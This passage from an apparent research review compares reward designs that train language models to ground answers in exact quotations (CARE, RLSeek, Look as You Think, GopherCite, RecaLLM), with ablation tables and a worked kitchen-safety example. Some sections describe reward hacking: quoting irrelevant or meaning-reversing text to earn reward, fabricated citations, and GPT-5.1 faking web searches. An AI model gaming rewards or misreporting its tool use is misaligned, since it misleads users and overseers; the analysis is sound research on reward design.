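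CARE also did far better on CofCA than the rival methods that Wang and colleagues tested, but those methods search the web. R1-Searcher, for instance, lowered the 7B Qwen model's score from 58.38 to 43.61. A web search tends to find the real facts, which are the wrong answers on this test, so the comparison is weak evidence about the presence reward.

### The contribution of the presence reward

To separate the parts of the method, Wang and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model with some of them left out:

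| Training | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | CofCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.64 | 58.47 | 46.96 | 30.78 | 58.38 | 48.25 |
| Cold start only | 42.24 | 47.08 | 61.51 | 33.82 | 59.21 | 48.77 |
| Cold start and GRPO, no presence reward | 37.66 | 62.59 | 70.57 | 43.85 | 57.26 | 54.39 |
| Presence reward added, no curriculum | 38.33 | 64.10 | 70.69 | 47.49 | 60.60 | 56.24 |
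| Full CARE, with curriculum | 48.11 | 63.45 | 70.11 | 45.57 | 64.56 | 58.36 |

Adding the presence reward raised the average from 54.39 to 56.24, about 1.9 of the 10.1 points that separate full CARE from the untrained model. GRPO without that reward had already added 5.6 points, the largest share, which fits the earlier evidence that rewarding answers alone can produce large gains.

The remaining 2.1 points, from 56.24 to 58.36, came with the curriculum. "No curriculum" in this experiment means training on DROP alone, so the full method adds a second dataset as well as a better order. Most of the benefit was on MultiFieldQA. The score there had fallen from 46.64 to 38.33, and the full method raised it to 48.11. Wang and colleagues describe MultiFieldQA as a test of long-form answers. Training on DROP's short answers may have made the model too terse for it, and MS MARCO's longer answers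 would correct that.

GRPO without the presence reward lowered the model's CofCA score from 59.21 to 57.26, slightly below its score before any training, even though its multi-step scores rose sharply. This drop would follow from the memory argument if training on answers alone had strengthened recall. With the presence reward, the CofCA score was 60.60, 3.3 points higher than without it. The reward also raised the MuSiQue score by 3.6 points but hardly changed the 2WikiMQA score.

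These differences are too small to be strong evidence. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and report a single score for each setting, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The two settings also differ in more than the presence reward. The run without it used the reward from DeepSeek-R1, which is given for correct answers and for marking off the reasoning but not for retrieval tags. Some of the 1.9 points may therefore come from rewarding the model for using the tags, whatever it puts in them.

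Wang and colleagues tested the quotations separately. They matched LongBench's HotpotQA questions to the original dataset, which labels the evidence, and compared the evidence in the models' outputs with the labelled sentences. They used two standard measures of text similarity. BLEU counts short runs of words that the texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. CARE scored highest on both measures with every model.

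This test therefore measures how closely the model's choice of sentences matches a crowd worker's, not whether the answer depended on those sentences. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the presence reward, because the cold start had already trained the model to reproduce labelled sentences from the same dataset.

The labels are also an imperfect standard. In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is which album features the song that kept The Wanted's "Lightning" off the top of the UK chart. The model quoted a sentence that placed "Lightning" behind Rihanna's "We Found Love", then found the album, *Talk That Talk*. The first quotation is essential to the answer, but all five supporting facts listed for this question come from the description of "We Found Love", and one of them is about its lyrics. A model would gain overlap with the labels by copying the line about the lyrics,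 while the sentence that identified the song contributes little.

### RLSeek: a penalty for inexact quotation

The same kind of check can work as a penalty. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to find hallucinations, meaning passages in a generated text that its source contradicts or doesn't support. The model goes through the text in steps, quotes the relevant part of the source at each one, and then lists the hallucinations.

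In one example, an article about a restaurant mentions takeout and catering, and the source is a table of the restaurant's attributes. A model that doesn't quote anything labels both claims consistent with the table, while a model that has to copy out the attributes finds only takeout among them and marks "catering services" as a hallucination.

The idea came from the mistakes of a detector trained with GRPO but without a reward for quoting. Its reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation when it found none of the right passages than when it found at least some. This is only a correlation, and hard cases might cause both the errors and the lack of quotations, so the idea was then tested by training.

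The main reward is the F1 overlap between the passages that the model lists and those that human annotators marked. From this Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty. If $D$ is the source and $Q_1, \ldots, Q_n$ are the quotations, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{penalty}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if any step has no quotation, or any quotation is empty} \\ \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \dfrac{\text{LCS}(Q_i, D)}{|Q_i|}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

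Here $\text{LCS}(Q_i, D)$ is the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the quotation that also occurs in the source, and $|Q_i|$ is the length of the whole quotation. A quotation copied exactly from the source receives no penalty.

This graded measure can penalise a misquotation much less than CARE's all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a model misquotes the cinema's prices as "ticket prices range from $10 to $14", where the source has $12. The first 34 of the 35 characters match, so the penalty is only 0.03, even though the model has changed the detail that matters. Under CARE's rule, the model would receive no presence reward.

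CARE's rule discourages a model from quoting often, because a response passes only if every quotation is exact. If each quotation has a 90% chance of being exact, independently of the others, a response with one quotation passes 90% of the time, and a response with five passes only 59% of the time. RLSeek averages over the quotations, so adding more of the same quality doesn't raise the expected penalty.

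RLSeek's experiments isolate the effect of penalizing a model for failing to quote better than CARE's do. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with human-marked hallucinations, a 7B model trained by GRPO without quotation scored 54.4. Instructing it to quote, without the penalty, raised the score to 54.9, and adding the penalty raised it to 57.5. The strongest earlier method scored 56.1. At 14B, RLSeek scored 60.1 and that earlier method scored 58.3.

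The penalty had a much larger effect on the quotations. Without it, only about 55% of the quoted text overlapped with the source, even though the model was told to copy word for word. With it, the overlap stayed close to 100%. A simple string comparison can therefore teach a model to copy accurately, and in this task accurate copying went together with somewhat better detection. But the penalty does not measure relevance, so an exact copy of the wrong sentence is not penalized either. Huang and colleagues used a language model to judge relevance, and it rated the quotations as relevant throughout training. If that is right, the main reward must have kept them relevant, since choosing useless evidence makes the hallucinations harder to find.

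Instructions alone helped stronger models less. Asking OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to quote before judging raised their scores by about one point each, compared with 4.5 points for Qwen3-14B.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to question answering. The main reward requires people to mark hallucinations in thousands of generated texts, so only the quotations need no labels. The task also gives a model less opportunity to answer from memory than question answering does. For example, general knowledge about restaurants can't establish whether a particular restaurant's listing mentions catering.

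### Look as You Think: evidence in page images

Comparing strings doesn't help when the context is an image. In *Look as You Think*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B vision-language model to answer questions about images of document pages. The model gives a page number and draws a box around the part of the page that each reasoning step refers to, instead of quoting it.

One question asks for the estimated number of cases of group B streptococcal disease in Latin America. The model first boxes a figure that looks relevant, then its caption, and then the slice of a pie chart that gives the figure of 24,000. A presence check would be pointless here, because any box drawn on a page is present on the page. Liu and colleagues check whether the contents of each box match what the model writes about it:

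1. A program cuts out the part of the image inside the box.
2. ColQwen2, a model made for searching document images, converts the cutting and the text of the reasoning step into vectors. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how closely the picture and the text agree in meaning.
3. The lowest similarity in the response, $S$, has to reach 0.3, so one badly placed box is enough to fail.
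4. The program also finds the largest overlap between any two boxes, $I$, which must not exceed a limit $\delta$. Otherwise a model could draw one good box and repeat it at every step.

The reward for the steps is then

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\mathbb{1}[S \ge 0.3] + \mathbb{1}[I \le \delta]}{2} \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} \ge \epsilon]$$

where each $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A model can therefore still narrow its search from a whole figure to a detail. In the streptococcal example the pie slice lies entirely within the figure, but it is so small that the overlap is only about 0.02.

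The threshold of 0.3 is a compromise. At 0.5, too few rollouts passed for the model to keep improving. At zero, every step passes, so every rollout earns the reward and the model can't learn anything from it.

The final factor in the formula makes the reward conditional on a sufficiently accurate answer. Neither CARE nor RLSeek has such a condition:

| | CARE | RLSeek | Look as You Think |
|---|---|---|---|
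| The model marks | Quoted text | Quoted text | A box on a page |
| The program measures | Whether every quotation occurs in the context | How much of each quotation is one copied stretch | Whether each box matches the step that cites it |
| Depends on a correct answer | No | No | Yes |
| Labels still needed | Supporting sentences, for the cold start | Hallucinated passages, for the main reward | Checked boxes for the cold start, and a box for each answer |

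This method also needs labels, as the last row shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the examples for the cold start, and people checked and corrected the boxes. During reinforcement learning, the model gets a further reward if the box for its final answer overlaps enough with a labelled one. Only the boxes for the intermediate steps need no labels in this phase.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on scientific papers and on Wikipedia pages, giving it either one page or several. Training without the step reward lowered the share of correct answers by 0.4 to 2.7 points across the four tests, and the share of correctly placed final boxes by 2.1 to 4.2 points. These losses are about as small as CARE's gain from its presence reward. The share of responses whose steps passed the similarity check fell by much more, 15.5 points on average, but that is close to what the step reward measures.

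The condition on the answer mattered a great deal. In one run, Liu and colleagues removed the separate rewards for the answer and for its box, so the model was rewarded only for its format and, if the answer was good enough, for its steps. On the test with several Wikipedia pages, it answered 59.0% of questions correctly, and 67.1% of its responses passed the step check. When they also removed the condition, 81.7% of responses passed the step check, but only 31.7% of the answers were correct.

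In the test with several pages from scientific papers, more responses again passed the check while correct answers fell from 50.7% to 37.6%. In the single-page tests, both measures fell slightly on Wikipedia, and on scientific papers the check rate rose while accuracy stayed level. With several pages, a model has more opportunity to describe some region accurately without finding the one that answers the question. CARE rewards quotations whether or not the answer is right, so it depends on the separate answer reward, which has a weight of 0.7, to prevent a similar fall in accuracy.

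## What a presence check excludes and what it lets through

A presence check reliably catches invented quotations, which is useful because language models often invent sources. But a quotation can pass the check even if it doesn't support the answer or the model didn't use it. The check also fails some properly grounded responses.

### Invented sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often twelve open models cited works that do not exist. The models had no documents to consult, so every citation came from memory. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

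The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about works that don't exist, so any citation offered for those was fake. The models came from three families, each at four stages of training: a base model and three later versions trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

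Each model answered every question under four prompts. One simply asked the question, one also requested at least two academic citations, one requested a long answer without mentioning citations, and one told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly. Naboulsi's statistical model gives these estimates for the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation:

| | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
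|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Later versions | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Length doesn't explain the rise, since asking for a long answer produced a rate of only about 45% in the later versions. The base models hardly cite at all, so their low rates don't show that they are careful. One base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for its final version. Among three more models that Naboulsi added, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations.

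The fabricated citations could be reward hacking. If the people or models that rate responses like to see sources but rarely look them up, a fake citation gets as much reward as a real one. Naboulsi predicted that, if this were the cause, training would raise fabrication fastest on obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest. But fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones, where the rate went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions.

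Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of supervised training, which involves no reward, so reward hacking can't easily explain that part. The later versions may be better at doing what the prompt asks, even when they have no real source to give. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

The study gives clearer evidence that a reward for citing sources, with no check that they exist, would favour models that invent more of them. Naboulsi built a simple scorer from surface features such as the number of citations and the plausibility of the author names. It scored a model's final version above its base version in 86% of pairs. That fell to 52% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the scorer was mostly rewarding quantity.

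Checking is much easier when a model has to quote from a supplied text, because a program can determine without error whether a string of characters occurs in a document. To check citations, Naboulsi had to search five databases and then use a language model with web access to judge the doubtful cases. This procedure was right on only about 72% of the 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, so the fabrication rates are rough.

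A presence check also lets through real citations that don't support the claims attached to them. Naboulsi planned to report such cases separately, but the judging model recorded none in tens of thousands of citations, probably because the judging missed them rather than because the models never made this mistake.

### Ten responses to one passage

Suppose the context is a short kitchen-safety notice:

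> If oil in a pan catches fire, turn off the heat, then cover the pan with a lid. Never put water on burning oil. Clean the extractor hood every month.

The question is "What should you put on a pan of burning oil?" and the reference answer is "A lid". Most language models could answer this without the notice. CARE's weights are 0.7 for the answer, 0.1 for the format and 0.2 for exact quotation, and every response below has its tags in order:

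| Text in the retrieval tags | Answer | Grounded? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cover the pan with a lid" | "A lid", read from the notice | Yes | 1.00 |
| "cover the pan with a lid" | "A lid", from memory | No | 1.00 |
| "Clean the extractor hood every month." | "A lid", from memory | No | 1.00 |
| "pan" | "A lid", from memory | No | 1.00 |
| The whole notice | "A lid", from memory | No | 1.00 |
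| The question itself | "A lid", from memory | No | 0.80, or 1.00 if the program also searches the question |
| "put water on burning oil" | "Water" | No | 0.30 |
| "switch off the hob and put a lid on the pan" | "A lid", read from the notice | Yes | 0.80 |
| "turn off the heat then cover the pan with a lid" | "A lid", read from the notice | Yes | 0.80, or 1.00 if the program ignores punctuation |
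| "firefighters recommend using a lid" | "A lid", from memory | No | 0.80 |

The first two responses are identical, so no program that examines only the response can tell them apart. The extractor-hood response is easier to recognise as a failure, but only for a program that can judge relevance.

Quoting a single word is the easiest and safest way to pass, because a longer quotation gives the model more chances to make a copying error. If a model copies each word correctly 99% of the time, a one-word quotation passes 99% of the time, the 18-word first sentence 83% of the time, and the whole 30-word notice 74% of the time. Even an empty pair of tags would pass in a carelessly written program, because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every text. The CARE paper doesn't mention empty quotations.

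If the model quotes the whole notice, the quotation certainly contains the relevant words, but the model hasn't selected anything, and a person checking the answer has to reread the entire text. This is impractical for a long document, because exact copying is difficult and response length is limited. The risk is greater with short passages, and models do copy more when training rewards sentences that the text supports.

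The "put water on burning oil" response is the most dangerous. Every word is in the notice, in the right order, but the quotation leaves out "Never" and so reverses the instruction. A model can also build a false statement out of several exact quotations. "Cover the pan with" and "water" both occur in the notice, and quoting them one after the other makes it appear to recommend what it forbids. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would prevent both errors, though a sentence can also mislead without the one before it.

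Two of the grounded responses lose the presence reward. The paraphrase conveys the notice accurately, but its words don't occur there in that order, so it scores 0.80, the same as the invented remark about firefighters. This result is defensible, since a model shouldn't present its own words as a quotation. But it means that the presence check measures how accurately a model copies, and that a grounded response can get the same score as an ungrounded one.

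Rejecting a quotation over a missing comma is harder to defend. A program could ignore punctuation, but it would then accept "15 mg" as a quotation of "1.5 mg". RLSeek's graded penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The missing comma interrupts the match after "heat", and the longest unbroken stretch covers 30 of the quotation's 47 characters, so the penalty is 0.36. For the wrong ticket price, which changed the meaning, the penalty is only 0.03.

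### Where the highest reward goes

Presence in the context is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a grounded answer. During training, a model can also earn the maximum reward of 1.00 without ever using the context, on any question it can answer from memory. A model that reads the kitchen notice and paraphrases it earns 0.80. If it switches to recalling the answer and quoting the line about the extractor hood, it earns 1.00, although its answer is no longer grounded. CARE's total reward is therefore hackable too.

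GRPO turns this difference into an update. Suppose three of five rollouts read the notice and paraphrase it, and the other two recall the answer and quote the extractor-hood line. The three grounded rollouts each get a reward of 0.8 and the two ungrounded ones each get 1, for a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of about 0.098. Each grounded rollout then has an advantage of −0.82 and each ungrounded one has +1.22, so the update from this group makes the grounded responses less likely.

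Over many questions, the outcome depends on how accurate each strategy is. Let $a$ be the average answer score of a model that reads the context, and $p$ the average score of one that answers from memory. If the reader paraphrases its evidence and the other model always quotes something exactly, their expected rewards are

$$0.7a + 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7p + 0.3$$

Recall earns more reward whenever $p > a - 0.29$. A model could therefore score up to 29 points (out of 100) lower on its answers and still earn more reward, purely because it copies exactly.

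This advantage disappears once the reader also learns to quote exactly. Both models then receive the full 0.3 for format and quotation, and whichever answers more accurately earns more. Since models usually answer better with the right text than without it, reading earns more total reward on any set of questions that memory alone can't answer.

The presence reward permits irrelevant quotations but does little to encourage them. Given the same answer, a relevant sentence and an irrelevant one of similar length receive the same reward, and quoting the relevant one may help the model get the answer right. The reward does encourage exact copying, which is easiest with short quotations, so the model could well drift towards shorter quotations before irrelevant ones.

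### Reward shaping theory

Reward shaping, an old technique in reinforcement learning, adds a bonus to guide a learner towards the real goal, but it can fail badly. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ that the learner can be in. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a bonus of

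$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential rises towards the goal, the cyclist gains by approaching and loses the same amount by moving away, so a full loop earns nothing. A bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. A bonus of any other form may do so, unless one assumes more about the task.

The theory applies to language models because, as Yang and colleagues describe in their survey of reinforcement learning, a state can be the prompt plus all the tokens that the model has written so far. Each new token moves the model to the next state, and developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1. Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_N$ the finished response. When the bonuses are added up, every potential in between cancels:

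$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can change which response is best, but the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ can't, because it is the same for every response to a prompt. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of zero, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner chooses the state worth 0. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends restores the guarantee.

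One could try to write CARE's presence reward in this form:

1. Let the potential be 0.2 if the response so far contains a quotation and every quotation is exact, and zero otherwise.
2. The model gains 0.2 when it completes its first exact quotation.
3. The finished response must have a potential of zero, so the model has to give back the 0.2 at the end.
4. The total bonus is zero, whether or not the model quoted anything.

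CARE lets the model keep the 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A bonus that met the condition wouldn't help here either, because it would change the total reward of every rollout for a question by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and GRPO's advantages would stay the same. Such bonuses are useful in algorithms that give credit to individual steps, where they can speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal.

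The guarantee preserves the policies that are optimal under the original reward. When that reward is for correct answers, these include policies that answer correctly from memory. A grounding reward is meant to stop some of these policies from being optimal, so a developer wouldn't want the guarantee anyway. The presence reward does exclude policies that answer correctly without an exact quotation, but it still allows those that answer correctly from memory and add an irrelevant quotation.

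Even without a guarantee, the presence reward isn't necessarily harmful. A perfect model could always answer correctly and also copy a few words, so the reward never makes a wrong answer the best available response. An imperfect model may have to choose between answering correctly and copying. With CARE's weights, exact quotation is worth as much as 0.29 of answer score, so a model could get a higher total reward even if focusing on copying made its answers worse. Yang and colleagues warn that every extra reward term gives a model something else to exploit, and this is one way that could happen.

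### What trained models have done

Most of these exploits are possibilities inferred from the scoring rule, but OpenAI has observed a similar failure with a different tool. A program can easily confirm that a model used its web browser, but this doesn't show that the model looked anything up. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.1 sometimes used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. They call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. One would expect this behavior if training had rewarded the model for using the browser, whatever it used it for.

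OpenAI's researchers found the behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, and it persisted in later models. They tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do it by having the model write the next response in conversations with an earlier model. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a test with imperfect copies of a model's tools can badly underestimate how often this kind of hack occurs.

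The evidence on CARE is more reassuring. After full training, its models' quotations overlapped more with the sentences that HotpotQA's crowd workers marked. The overlap should have fallen if the models had learned to quote irrelevant text. Measured by BLEU, it rose from 8.5 after the cold start alone to 16.9 after full training for the 7B Qwen model, and from 15.7 to 22.7 for the 14B one. The LLaMA model's score rose from 0.2 to 18.4, though the low starting score suggests that it was hardly quoting the evidence before.

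This fits the view that a presence reward permits irrelevant quotation but doesn't lead models to it, at least over 350 steps after a cold start with well-chosen evidence. A longer run, or one that began with poor quotations, might give a different result.

Wang and colleagues also publish two complete responses from a CARE model. In both, the model closes every retrieval tag and doesn't repeat itself, so neither shows a breakdown that would suggest obvious reward hacking. But each illustrates a weakness in the scoring.

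One is the response about the song that kept The Wanted's "Lightning" off the top of the chart. Its second quotation ends "Talk That Talk (2011." with no closing bracket. HotpotQA's labelled version of the sentence has the bracket, though its wording also differs slightly elsewhere. If the model's context also had the bracket, a strict search would reject a relevant and otherwise accurate quotation because of one missing character, and under CARE's rule the whole response would lose the presence reward.

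The other question is about the population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, a constituency in Hong Kong. The model quotes a sentence that places the constituency in Hong Kong, then one that gives Hong Kong's population as 7,413,070 in 2021. It also quotes the constituency's population, 12,817, before correctly identifying the city's population as the one needed. The constituency figure doesn't support the final answer, but the model used it to rule out an alternative, so even a check for relevance could penalise sensible reasoning.

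Wang and colleagues' evaluation marks the answer, 7413070, as wrong because the reference answer is "7.2 million". HotpotQA dates from 2018, so its answer is older than the figure the model quoted. With the training weights, the response would score 0 for its answer and at most 0.30 in total. A model that answered "7.2 million" from memory and quoted any phrase from the context would score 1.00.

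## Exact copying by design and rewards for the right passage

Under CARE's rule, a response can lose its whole presence reward because of one missing bracket. A developer can avoid this by using a program that makes misquotation impossible. While the model is writing a quotation, the program blocks every word that would depart from the source.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. The 280-billion-parameter model read pages from a Google search, answered the question, and then quoted one of the pages in support. A filter restricted each quotation to text from those pages. After brief supervised training, the model quoted word for word about 75% of the time even without the filter.

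Human raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. On a set of real Google queries, answers from the best version of GopherCite passed both tests 80% of the time. Menick and colleagues also paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Every sentence would pass a check that the quotation appears in the source, but the raters accepted only 3.5% of the pairs. Exact quotation is therefore of little use unless something else steers the model to the right sentence. GopherCite used a second model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons, to do this.

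Even an exact and relevant quotation can mislead. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters marked the answer as supported. Some true claims, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", have no short quotation to support them. GopherCite also writes its answer before the quotation, so the quotation can't influence the answer.

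### Copying under a mask

Whitecross and Rahimi trained RecaLLM to copy passages while it reasons, and it uses a similar filter before the answer instead of after it. They had found that models often work out what to look up but then fail to copy the matching text. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to solve a maths problem and then find the solution in a table of more than 200 rows. It correctly reached 2880, but gave the value in that row as "aNdVypRo8F" instead of "oWIO76jOH4". When Whitecross and Rahimi interrupted the model after the maths and supplied the start of the correct row, "2880,", it continued with the same wrong value.

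With this help, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed the row correctly 40.7% of the time in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the question named the row directly, so the model didn't have to do any maths first, it was right 80.6% of the time.

When RecaLLM needs something from its context, it writes a marker that opens a recall span. Let $c$ be the searchable context, which is the prompt plus everything the model wrote before this span, and let $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ be the tokens it has copied so far. The next token must come from the set

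$$\mathcal{A} = \{v : \text{the string } r_1 \ldots r_k\, v \text{ occurs in } c\}$$

or be the marker that closes the span. A program called a mask gives every other token a probability of zero.

Take the kitchen notice again ("If oil in a pan catches fire, turn off the heat, then cover the pan with a lid. Never put water on burning oil. Clean the extractor hood every month."), with the question "What should you put on a pan of burning oil?" Treat each word as one token and ignore punctuation:

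1. When the span opens, the model can choose any word in the notice or the question. It can't choose "firefighters", which is in neither.
2. Suppose it chooses "the". This word occurs three times, followed by "heat", "pan" and "extractor", so the model must choose one of those or close the span.
3. Suppose it chooses "pan". "The pan" occurs only once, so the next word must be "with", unless the model stops.
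4. The same applies to "a" and "lid". After "lid" the model can stop, or run on into "Never put water".

The mask guarantees an exact quotation, but it can also make the model write a quotation it would not otherwise have written. Suppose the model opens a span with "put", on the way to "put a lid on the pan". Without the mask, it would continue with "a" 90% of the time, "out" 4%, "on" 3% and "water" 2%, and close the span 1% of the time. In the notice and the question, only "water" and "on" ever follow "put". The mask therefore removes "a" and "out" and rescales the remaining options to 50% for "on", 33% for "water", which would start the quotation "put water on burning oil", and 17% for closing the span. The mask doesn't prevent such openings, but training should teach the model to avoid them.

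A recall span can also repeat the model's own mistakes, because the searchable context includes its earlier output. In the table test, Qwen3-8B wrote the false row "2880, aNdVypRo8F" in its reasoning. If RecaLLM wrote the same row and later began a recall span with "2880,", the mask would allow either the true value or the false one to follow.

A mask doesn't identify where the right passage begins or ends either. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random strings. On average, the models' output was exactly right 51.9% of the time without a mask and 51.6% with one that allowed only continuations found in the source. The mask raised the score on code from 76.9% to 89.4% but lowered the score on contracts from 13.7% to zero, because the clauses had to go inside a data format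 that the mask didn't accommodate. The average rose to 70.3% with a small add-on trained to control when copying starts, how far it continues and when it stops.

*CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way to guarantee exact copying. The model gives the start and end positions of the text to keep, and a program copies it. The model can still give the wrong positions, so here too it has to learn which passage to choose.

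### Rewarding overlap with the right passage

Rewarding a model for including a quotation can't train it to choose the right passage. A mask makes every quotation exact, so once every rollout in a group contains one, they all get the same reward and it has no effect.

Whitecross and Rahimi therefore reward the model for quoting from gold passages, which are passages labelled as containing the evidence. Because the mask makes every span an exact copy, a program can locate it in the context and count the characters it shares with the gold passage. If $|g|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the gold passage and the span, and $|g \cap s|$ is the length of the part they share, the overlap is

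$$F_1(g, s) = \frac{2\,|g \cap s|}{|g| + |s|}$$

Each gold passage is then scored on the span that overlaps it most, up to a cap $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(g) = \frac{\min\left(\max_s F_1(g, s),\ \tau\right)}{\tau}$$

The cap $\tau$ is there because a question often depends on only a small part of a passage. Once a span reaches the cap, copying more adds no reward. For ordinary questions $\tau$ is 0.4, which a model reaches by quoting a quarter of the gold passage and nothing outside it. For exact lookups $\tau$ is 0.9, which requires quoting about 82% of the passage, again with nothing outside it.

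Two penalties multiply the average of these scores. The first is for too many spans. If a response has $N$ spans and $T$ tokens, and the task allows $N_{\text{free}}$ spans without penalty, then

$$d = \frac{N - N_{\text{free}}}{T/1024}, \qquad P_{\text{density}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\max(0,\ d-4)/4}$$

For questions that need several passages, a response is allowed four spans regardless of length, plus more as it gets longer. A response of 1,024 tokens can contain eight spans without penalty, but 12 spans halve the reward and 16 cut it to a quarter. A response twice as long can contain 12 spans without penalty, so a model could also avoid the penalty by writing more.

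The second penalty is for malformed spans:

$$P_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{short}} + N_{\text{mismatch}}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N_{\text{short}}$ is the number of spans shorter than five characters and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the difference between the numbers of opening and closing markers. GopherCite's training similarly penalized empty and very short quotations.

Suppose the first sentence of the kitchen notice is the gold passage, and a response contains a single recall span. With $\tau = 0.4$, the reward for the span is as follows:

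| Text in the recall span | Overlap ($F_1$) | Recall reward |
|---|---|---|
| "cover the pan with a lid" | 0.47 | 1 |
| "If oil in a pan catches fire" | 0.52 | 1 |
| The whole notice | 0.69 | 1 |
| "cover" | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| "pan" | 0.07 | 0, because the span is too short |
| "Clean the extractor hood every month." | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a presence reward, this one gives nothing for copying the line about the extractor hood and little for copying a single word. Copying the whole notice earns full reward only because the notice is so short. If the gold passage were 600 characters of an 8,000-character context, copying the entire context would earn 0.35.

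The second row shows a remaining weakness. "If oil in a pan catches fire" doesn't help anyone decide what to put on the pan, but quoting it gets the same reward as quoting the instruction itself, because both are in the gold passage. The reward can't be more precise than the labels, and it doesn't measure whether the model used the quotation.

During training, the number of spans per response fell from 20–40 to 5–7 while overlap with the gold passages rose, so the model didn't respond to this reward by copying everything.

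### Removing the reward or the mask

RecaLLM's reinforcement learning used 20,000 examples of ten kinds of task. Whitecross and Rahimi trained the Qwen2.5-7B version again without the recall reward, by fixing it at 1 for every response, and once more without the mask. The scores are averages over several context lengths:

| Task | Full training | No recall reward | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need one passage | 63.4 | 53.8 | 69.5 |
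| Questions that need several passages | 62.2 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| Exact lookup | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
| Exact lookup after a maths problem | 92.8 | 88.6 | 72.1 |
| Short maths problems | 61.0 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Classification from examples | 77.9 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Questions about one long document | 72.2 | 76.0 | 72.2 |
| Counting votes | 86.5 | 70.1 | 90.6 |
| Ranking search results | 38.8 | 28.0 | 35.3 |
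| Listing answers with citations | 61.8 | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| Average | 71.3 | 65.5 | 69.4 |

Removing the mask lowered scores most on lookups, where a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. But scores on ordinary questions about passages rose by 6.1 and 8.0 points. The same pattern appeared on HELMET, a benchmark of varied long-context tasks, where removing the mask raised the model's score on questions about retrieved passages from 69.4 to 78.3 but lowered its score on exact recall from 96.2 to 87.7. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that free generation gives the model more flexibility where exact wording matters less. A developer who mainly wants answers to questions about documents may therefore do better with the overlap reward and no mask, accepting some inexact quotations.

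The recall reward mattered more on average. Without it, scores on questions about passages fell by 9.6 and 7.4 points. The largest fall, 16.4 points on counting votes, is harder to explain. That task has no gold passages, and full training gives every response the full overlap score on it, so the model can't have learned from the reward what to quote there. The loss might come from removing the penalties, from habits learned on other tasks, or from chance. Whitecross and Rahimi report only one score for each version, so we can't tell which. This task accounts for 1.6 points of the 5.8-point fall in the average.

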